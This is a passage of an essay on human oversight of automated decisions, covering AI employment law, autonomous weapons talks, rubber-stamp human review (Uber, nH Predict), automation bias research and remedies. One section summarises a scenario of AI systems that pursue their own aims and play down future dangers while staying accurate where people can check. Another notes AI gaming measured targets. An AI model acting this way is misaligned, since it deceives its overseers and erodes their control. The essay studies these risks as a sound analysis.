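A duty to corroborate is stronger than a duty to involve a person, because a manager who just clicks "approve" hasn't corroborated anything. But the act doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer may claim that the score was only one factor. The act partly deals with this by requiring the employer, once someone shows that it used an automated system, to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A union can waive the requirements in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

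The act is narrower than an earlier version, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. He called that bill "overly broad" and objected that it required businesses to give notice even when they used harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). It would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). The new act therefore leaves out hiring, although being refused a job by a machine may matter to someone just as much as losing one.

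Another new California law, AB 1979, allows AI to advise but bars hospitals and clinics from letting it replace the judgement of a licensed professional, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define control or arrange for anyone to verify it. Their statement covers only the decision itself, so AI could still detect a suspected attack, estimate its size and prepare the options that a president would have a few minutes to consider. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep people in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons.

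Leaders give up little by making this promise, since they have no obvious wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies want them. A drone that can choose a target by itself, for example, keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, so the operator may not know exactly what, when or where they will strike.

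The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about whether they also need a treaty that bans some of these weapons and restricts the rest.

A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that a group of experts should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether to make it binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a treaty,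 but they didn't get the consensus they needed.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, and any single country can block a proposal under the convention, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people.

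### Where to draw the line

A government that reserved every decision for people would lose most of the benefits of automation, so it has to choose which ones to reserve. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) considers how far AI should help govern AI and looks for guidance in American administrative law. Congress faces a similar problem with any expert agency, which may not want the same things as the legislators who gave it power.

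Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a "major question". In the invented city, the council could let the benefit agent adjust payments so that poor tenants spend at most a third of their income on rent. The council would have to vote on each change to who qualifies or to how strongly payments follow rents.

Caputo suggests that some matters might be best left off-limits to AI, such as setting thresholds for critical risks or deciding how the military uses autonomous AI. Even there, he says, AI systems might do the design work under substantial human instruction and oversight. For example, an AI system could research and propose a risk threshold, which an accountable person could accept or reject.

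Courts often can't judge whether an agency made the right technical choice, but they can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than ones invented afterwards. Agencies also have to let the public comment on new rules, because the public may know things the experts don't. A tenant might point out, for example, that seasonal workers can't prove their income in winter. An AI model's reasons are harder to check, because the explanation it produces may not reflect how it reached its decision. But Caputo thinks tools for inspecting models could eventually provide a better guarantee that the stated reasons are real than courts get from human agencies.

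He calls his analysis preliminary, and the US Supreme Court is still revising the law it draws on. The city's main difficulty would be recognising a major question. Before anyone had worked out the feedback between the agents, the benefit response of 0.5 would have looked like a technical setting, and the council would have had no reason to reserve it. The council could require a vote on any setting that might move average rents by more than 1%, but someone would first have to simulate the agents together to identify those settings.

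Reserving rules instead of individual cases also makes the work more manageable. A council that can properly debate 50 questions a year can't examine 50 million payments, but it can debate the formula used to calculate them. This advantage may not last if the number of automated systems doubles every year, because each system has its own rules.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the council keeps the final vote on housing policy, but an AI system drafts every option. The system screens thousands of reforms and presents three, none of which would change bank lending. The councillors can choose freely among the three, but they don't know what was left out. They could ask the system's critics to draft an option, state their aims before seeing any proposal, and send the whole list back. If they adopted the option the system ranked first 98 times out of 100, the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling would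 suggest that the system was in effect making the decisions. But they might have agreed that often because the proposals were good, and someone would have to examine the rejected options to tell.

A decision can also become hard to identify when organisations split it into parts. One agent estimates a tenant's income, another rates her risk of fraud, and a third stops the benefit of anyone above a certain rating. Each looks like a minor technical step. A sensible approach, based on the SCHUFA ruling, is to look at the effect on the person and identify which steps largely determined it. A rule could then require an official to decide whenever a tenant stands to lose her home or income, however many agents were involved. The official would need evidence from all of them, or she would be unable to explain the result, like a bank that can't explain a credit score.

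Reserving decisions for people doesn't help when nobody decided the outcome. In the invented city, nobody decided that rents should rise by 10%, so the council can't reserve that decision for itself. It can instead reserve control over the settings that produced the rise, but only if it knows which ones they are.

Reserving a decision for people can cause delays that hurt those it is meant to protect. Suppose 400 tenants a day apply for emergency help to avoid eviction, and city officials can decide only 300 cases a day. After 30 days there is a backlog of 3,000 cases, and a new applicant waits ten days. Now suppose an AI agent may approve clear cases at once, but only an official may refuse an application. If three quarters of the cases are clear, officials have 100 to decide each day and no backlog forms. The city will pay some people who don't qualify, but that is easier to correct than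 an eviction.

This solution works where one kind of mistake is clearly easier to reverse than the other. It doesn't work for a ship under missile attack, because both shooting and waiting may kill people. A missile may arrive within seconds, so navies already use defensive guns that can fire automatically, and the people on board decide beforehand when to switch them on. A decision to use nuclear weapons is different, because delay gives people time to discover that a warning was false. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

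### Why such limits may be stopgaps

Even a well-drawn line may not hold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that limits on AI usually give up something valuable, and that the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to evade them. A company may keep a manager's name on each decision while leaving the substance to an AI system. (Researchers have found that people often approve automated results without checking them.)

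California's law, which lets the state fine an employer $500 per violation, shows how this could happen. Suppose properly corroborating a dismissal takes $120 of a manager's time. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, skipping the work saves an employer $120 and costs it $50 in fines on average. Inspectors would have to catch about one in four before the fine alone made compliance worthwhile. The full deterrent is stronger, because prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. But as automated systems improve, employers will have more to gain by leaving decisions to them, while the fine stays the same unless lawmakers raise it.

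Countries are also tempted to automate decisions. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One reserves many decisions for people and grows by 2% a year, while the other automates them and grows by 5%. After 20 years, the second economy is almost 80% larger. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the states where people have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. They conclude that without international coordination, such limits will mostly serve as stopgaps, although these may be important steps towards something more lasting.

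The growth rates are invented, and nobody knows how much reserved decisions would slow growth. A council vote on the benefit formula every few years will hardly affect the economy. The weapons talks fit the argument better. Countries readily promise human control over nuclear launches, which requires them to give up little, but some of the strongest military powers oppose binding limits on weapons that could give them an advantage.

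### Prohibitions that have held

Some costly prohibitions have nevertheless lasted for decades. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including those then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost business instead of gaining it. Rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change, and manufacturers developed substitutes. When someone began making one of the banned chemicals again, scientists detected the new emissions in the atmosphere and traced much of them to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

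Aviation has a rule closer to reserved decisions. Autopilots fly large passenger planes for most of a journey, and airlines could save money by using one pilot per flight, but aviation authorities still require at least two. Inspectors can easily count the pilots, and a country can refuse entry to airlines that break its safety rules. Pilots' unions also have a strong incentive to report violations.

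The ban on blinding laser weapons, agreed in 1995, has also held, though this is weaker evidence because armies had not come to depend on them. A ban can fail when it matters more to an army and nobody can check compliance. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years.

These cases suggest that the stopgap argument is too pessimistic about rules when outsiders can see violations and violators have something to lose. The EU can create some of the same pressure, because its data protection law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A bank that ignores Article 22 risks losing customers there, wherever it is based. Armies don't depend on market access in this way, so a weapons treaty would need another means of enforcement.

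The greater problem with most reserved decisions is that outsiders can't see whether a person really made them. Residents can watch a council vote, and a court can count its jurors. But a dismissed worker's file will contain the same signature whether her manager spent two seconds or two hours on the evidence.

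## When human review becomes a formality

Many laws rely on human review even though a signature can't show how carefully anyone looked at the case. Review costs less than having a person decide from scratch, mainly because a reviewer spends less time on each case. Whether review protects anybody depends on what the reviewer can do in that time.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the benefit agent in the invented city proposes to end 400 tenants' payments a day, and one of two officials has to approve each proposal. Each official works seven hours a day, so they have about two minutes per case. Reading a tenant's file properly takes 20 minutes, so together they can review 42 cases a day and can only click through the rest.

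Besides more time, an official needs the tenant's evidence, not just the agent's summary of it. She also needs the competence to recognise a mistake and the authority to change the result. She must be able to disagree without being punished. If her manager treats every override as a delay, she will soon learn to approve whatever the agent recommends.

The official corrects a faulty decision only when all five conditions hold. If each holds in 80% of cases, independently of the others, she corrects about a third of the faults (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Training that made her perfectly competent would raise this only to 41% (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41). If any one condition never holds, she corrects no faults.

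Lumbroso points out that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. In his view, review fails when someone approves something whose grounds nobody could find if they tried. His example is AI coding agents that ask a person to allow a command when she has no realistic way to assess its consequences in the time available.

### What the law asks for

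Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

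The organisation that uses the system also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

The two articles therefore cover information, competence and authority. Neither mentions how many cases a reviewer may handle, how long she gets for each, or what happens to her if she often disagrees. A court could read "necessary support" to include enough time, but Article 26 also leaves the organisation free to decide how to organise its own resources. The two officials in the city might approve 358 files without reading them and still formally satisfy both articles.

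Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. But the Act only requires the company that makes the system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. The bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and depends partly on how that organisation motivates its staff. The maker can add an on-screen warning, but has no control over a benefit official's caseload.

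Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators could easily enforce the rule. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on a system, an inspector would need to know what the reviewer should have decided, and often nobody knows that.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review plays two roles in British data protection law. Such review determines whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and organisations must also provide it to comply with the law. The first role creates an awkward incentive, because a company may escape the stricter rules by adding a reviewer to an automated process, even if the reviewer achieves nothing.

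Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tries to keep human review from becoming a formality. Under its audit guidance, *Human review*, reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions. Its draft guidance on automated decisions also says that rubber-stamping a recommendation is not enough, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. But the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement.

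On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, asked for stronger rules. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections, along with missing transparency and the lack of an effective remedy. It also describes AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee believes a "human in the loop" should not count if that person lacks the information or independence to examine the result properly.

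The committee wants the government to make this clear in regulations and to give the people affected enough information to challenge a decision, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The information may matter more than the regulations, since a tenant who could lose her benefit will read her own file more carefully than an official with 200 files will. The ICO was less worried about the law and told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The campaign group Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

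### A symbolic act

Courts have already had to decide whether a human review was real. Uber notified drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, which ended their work through the app. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the cases, records that there was no personal contact. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court in Amsterdam accepted this.

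The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court Chambers, so the decisions counted as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber also couldn't rely on trade secrets to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

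The court ordered Uber to explain which factors had led to the dismissals and how much weight they had carried. Six months later a district court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers. The resulting penalty was €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union behind the case.

The ruling matters because the court examined what the reviewers had done instead of treating their presence as enough. If other courts follow it, a company gains no legal benefit from a reviewer who approves everything. But the drivers needed a union, lawyers and an appeal to establish this, and few people who lose a job or a benefit have all three.

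### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Poor working conditions explain only part of the problem. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that research gave little reason to believe people could provide the oversight these policies required. He also argued that the promise of oversight made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and left front-line officials to take the blame. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and then put its case to the public.

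Two years later, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the largest summary of the experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which combined the results of 106 of them. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower performance, especially in tasks that involved making a decision. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little direct evidence about today's systems, but the pattern becomes more worrying as AI improves.

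Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the benefit agent gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. An official catches 40% of its 50 mistakes and fixes 20, but she also wrongly overturns 4% of its correct decisions, which adds 38 new mistakes. The city ends up with 68 mistakes instead of 50. If the agent improves until it makes only 10 mistakes and the official stays as she is, her review raises the total from 10 to about 46. To be useful, she has to become more selective about when she overrides the agent as it gets better. (Her mistakes may still do less harm than the agent's if she only ever overturns decisions to stop someone's benefit.)

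Experts also make the opposite error of accepting bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

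Hiring and lending are closer to the decisions that Article 14 covers. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make such decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and many needed clearer guidance on when to override the system.

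A University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), found something similar with 528 people who screened job applicants. Without AI advice, they chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI was severely biased towards one group, they followed its recommendations in about 90% of cases. Both studies used staged decisions. A manager who has to work with the person she hires might look more carefully, but the participants also didn't have a queue of other cases or a boss who wanted them to agree.

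Asking reviewers to research each case before they approve it may not be enough either. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in wrong AI answers after looking into them.

### The nH Predict case

In the United States, many older people get their public health insurance, Medicare, through private insurers. These insurers decide how long to pay for a patient's stay in a nursing home after an illness or injury. naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care a patient would need. The tool compared the patient with a database of about six million earlier patients.

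Human case managers followed each patient's progress. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described this work in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Managers first told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, then narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023. A former case manager said the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

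For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the company measured the target across a whole caseload, a case manager could give one patient an extra week, but she would have to cut seven days from other patients' stays. Either way, she had little room to act on what she saw at the bedside.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to a lawsuit that his family joined, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after 19 days of therapy, although the people treating him thought he needed more. He appealed and lost. His family paid about $150,000 for his care until he died the following year.

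According to the lawsuit, more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong. If so few patients appealed, though, nearly everyone who lost cover relied on the case managers and doctors to get it right.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps plan care, and that doctors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed, partly because the insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

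If STAT's account is right, case managers lacked the freedom to disagree with the tool. They often had clinical training, knew their patients and could recommend a longer stay, so an inspector who checked only competence, information and formal authority might have found nothing wrong. The target also removed the evidence needed to find the tool's faults, because a prediction looks accurate when staff have to make stays match it.

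At another insurer, reviewers lacked time. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Even an independent doctor cannot read a patient's file that quickly. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

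In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that organisations commonly penalise the person whom the AI Act expects to override the system. She also describes contractors who graded an AI model's answers for OpenAI, several of whom lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. So even a reviewer who is supposed to give an independent human opinion may use AI to do the work, and the company may not find out for months.

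### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who has time, information and independence can still lose her competence. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong, which people do badly, and take over when it does. By then she may not have controlled the process by hand for months, and she has to deal with a situation the machine couldn't handle.

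Bainbridge noticed that this could stay hidden in a factory for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand and could rely on that knowledge. Their successors would not have it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The missing junior loop, described earlier, concerns people who never acquire a skill. Bainbridge's argument also applies to people who already have one, and *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, provides some evidence from doctors in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. The study covered four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen,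 and it counted only the colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors afterwards missed about six more people with adenomas per hundred examined.

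The study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed. In the later period, doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, lower than their earlier rate without it. AI doesn't normally make doctors worse while they are using it, so something else probably changed too, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The six-point fall is therefore better treated as a warning than as a measure of how much skill the doctors lost.

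Research on pilots suggests which skills fade first. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). With the automation switched off, the pilots still handled the controls well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Reviewers of automated decisions depend almost entirely on mental skills like these.

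### Making review real

The most direct remedy is to limit how many cases each official reviews. American laboratories have had such a rule for decades. Staff who examine cervical smears under a microscope may view at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes per slide. Congress required limits after newspapers exposed laboratories that had rushed the work and missed cancers. If the city allowed 20 minutes per case, it would need 19 officials instead of two to review 400 cases a day, and twice as many if the number of cases doubled.

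Organisations can also make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people. Those using the designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away, but participants liked these designs least.

*Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found that those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Committing first makes people more independent, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. It also gives up most of the savings from automation, because a person has to work through every case. A city could limit this extra work by hiding the agent's answer in a random tenth of cases, which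 would at least show how often officials reach the same conclusion by themselves.

In random audits of reviewers, a second official would re-examine some cases from the beginning. The American rules on cervical smears also require a supervisor to recheck at least a tenth of the cases that staff have judged normal. Checks like these may change how people work as well as catch mistakes. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), students who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of automation bias than students who did not. An audit that counted disagreements with the agent as errors would have the opposite effect, as the targets at naviHealth apparently did.

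Planted errors test reviewers more directly. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether staff notice them. The fake images also counter people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people overlooked 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As an AI system improves and its mistakes become rarer, a reviewer has more reason to expect that the next case is fine, but planted errors keep her looking.

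The city could plant 50 wrong decisions in an official's queue over a year, such as one based on a tenant's income that the agent had counted twice, and cancel them before they took effect. If she caught 30, her detection rate would be about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. If she caught two, the result would show that her signature meant little. The test would give the council evidence of whether she was reading the decisions, which a file of signatures can't provide. But the planted errors would have to resemble those the agent really makes, and the test couldn't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

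Practice without AI could slow the loss of skill. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Hospitals could similarly ask doctors to do some colonoscopies unaided, though if the AI helps to find cancers early, those patients would be more likely to have a cancer found late. Having doctors practice on recorded examinations would avoid that risk. The Polish study didn't test how much practice would have prevented the decline, so a hospital would have to keep measuring its doctors' unaided detection rates to set the right amount.

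Lumbroso's less demanding suggestion is that an AI system's report on finished work should always name what the system did not verify. A reviewer with two minutes would then at least know where to look. Someone would still have to check that the list was complete.

Caseload limits and a prior judgement on every case cost more with each additional decision, and a tool that helped officials read faster would only postpone the problem. Audits, planted errors and practice cost far less, because the city learns about as much from 50 planted errors when an official handles 10,000 cases a year as when she handles 1,000. Their cost rises with the number of reviewers and the number of different systems each reviewer has to understand.

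The cheaper remedies can reveal that review has become a formality, but they can't give reviewers more time. If the city can't afford 19 officials, its two current officials could properly review 42 cases a day between them, choosing some at random and the rest by how much harm a mistake would do. The city would then have to treat the other 358 as automated decisions and tell those tenants that nobody had read their files. The tenants would have a better reason to appeal than if an official had signed each decision.

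## Staying in charge by results, proofs or simpler systems

People have always depended on systems that nobody fully understood, often with good results. Yet most proposals for keeping people in charge assume that governing a system requires practical understanding of it. A city that can't afford to have anyone read most of its benefit decisions might reasonably ask whether anyone needs to understand them.

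### Governing what nobody understands

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). In his example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin. Hardly any of them know why it has become scarce, but the price is all they need to know. Hayek argued that no central planner could arrange this, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people who each know their own circumstances.

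Customers and voters also manage without much understanding. Someone who buys bad bread can go to another bakery without learning how to bake, and voters can dismiss a government whose budget they couldn't explain. The philosopher Karl Popper thought the power to remove bad rulers without bloodshed mattered more to democracy than who should rule. On this view, residents stay in charge of an automated city as long as they can see how well they are living and can replace whoever runs it.

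This argument is a strong reason not to expect anyone to understand a whole society, but it gives weaker support for doing without understanding altogether, because in Hayek's economy somebody understands each part. The manufacturer who cuts back on tin, for example, knows which of his products can do without it. If software agents ran the mine, the factory and the trade between them, perhaps nobody would have that local knowledge.

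### When results mislead

Judging by results works for bread because the buyer tastes it the same day and a bad loaf does little harm. Public policies rarely show their results so quickly or do so little harm when they fail.

Organisations can improve their score on a measure without improving what it stands for, as Christiano feared AI systems would do on a large scale. English hospitals once had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) describes how some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock wouldn't start. Software that searches for the easiest way to meet a target would probably find such tricks sooner than hospital managers did.

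People also find it hard to give credit for preventing harm. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

Even patient voters may be unable to tell whether a policy works. Suppose a new benefit agent slows the city's rent growth by one percentage point a year, while growth varies by about three points from year to year for other reasons. After n years, the uncertainty in average growth is 3/√n points. It would take 36 years for the improvement to be twice this uncertainty, a common standard for taking an effect seriously. Comparing the city with similar ones might shorten the wait, but the city would probably still replace the agent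 several times before it knew whether the first one had helped. And if high rents had driven out half the city's nurses in the meantime, a fall in rents wouldn't necessarily bring them back.

The standard for judging results can also shift. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noted that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks of their early careers as normal, so nobody saw the full extent of a long decline. Similarly, tenants who have always spent half their income on rent may not see this as a failure.

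AI could speed up this shift by influencing what people want. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes how this might happen. In his scenario, people come to accept that AI systems sometimes pursue their own aims, and most prefer AI that is accurate where they can check it but plays down future dangers. Anyone who judged such a system by its past answers would rate it highly.

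### Handing decisions to aligned AI

Davidson offers this scenario as his best case for a worry he only partly shares. He thinks handing decisions to AI could be very good for people if the AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it reliably tries to do what they want. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so aligned AI could handle difficult problems better and increase people's "effective control of the situation". In such a world, he says, leaving big decisions to people would be like leaving them to a ten-year-old.

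Effective control here means getting the outcome you want, whoever makes the choices along the way. An airline passenger who wants to reach Lisbon has more effective control if she leaves the flying to the pilot. Similarly, suppose a mayor wants to keep rent rises below 3% a year. She could meet that target in four years out of ten by setting benefits herself, while an aligned AI agent could meet it in eight. She would have more effective control if she let the agent set them.

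Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving whatever it does, and no person will have real power. If it serves the president personally, a republic could turn into a dictatorship. He compared the first case to Britain, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name although the king has little say over them. Another reader objected that kings lost their power openly, through rebellions and executions. Davidson asked why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aim of protecting its people.

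They also disagreed about how much alignment would be enough. Kulveit thinks people could still lose their influence even if AI did what its developer wanted and resolved conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. Davidson would be much less worried in that case. Kulveit accepts that the danger would disappear if AI carried out what humanity would want after careful reflection, but a definition that strong assumes most of the problem is already solved.

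In the invented city, all three agents are aligned in the ordinary sense that each does what its organisation wants, and rents still rise by 10%. To change this through alignment, the city would need a fourth agent with authority over the other three and instructions on how to weigh a landlord's income against a tenant's rent.

If the council wrote those instructions and could replace the agent, Davidson's case would be fairly persuasive. He makes it depend on strong evidence of deep alignment. But if nobody understood the agent's decisions, much of the council's evidence would have to come from results, which can look good for years while something is going wrong.

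### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians can trust some results without waiting to see how they turn out, because a computer can check a proof line by line. This check can establish that a claim is true even if nobody understands why.

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that there is no denser way to stack spheres than the one greengrocers use for oranges. After four years, twelve referees were only 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales started a project to check the proof by computer, and the project ran from 2003 to 2014.

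To write proofs that a computer can check, mathematicians now mostly use a programming language called Lean. A large part of Lean translates what a person or an AI system has written into very basic steps. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and uses the rule that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The kernel confirms that the rule applies, and it checks a proof with a million steps in the same way.

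On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written largely by an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs.

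The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But more than half of the proofs have not been checked by Lean, and he is concerned that some of these may contain serious mistakes.

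Many mathematicians complained that they couldn't follow the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Others were delighted. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era, according to Infobae. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that when leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean, said AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

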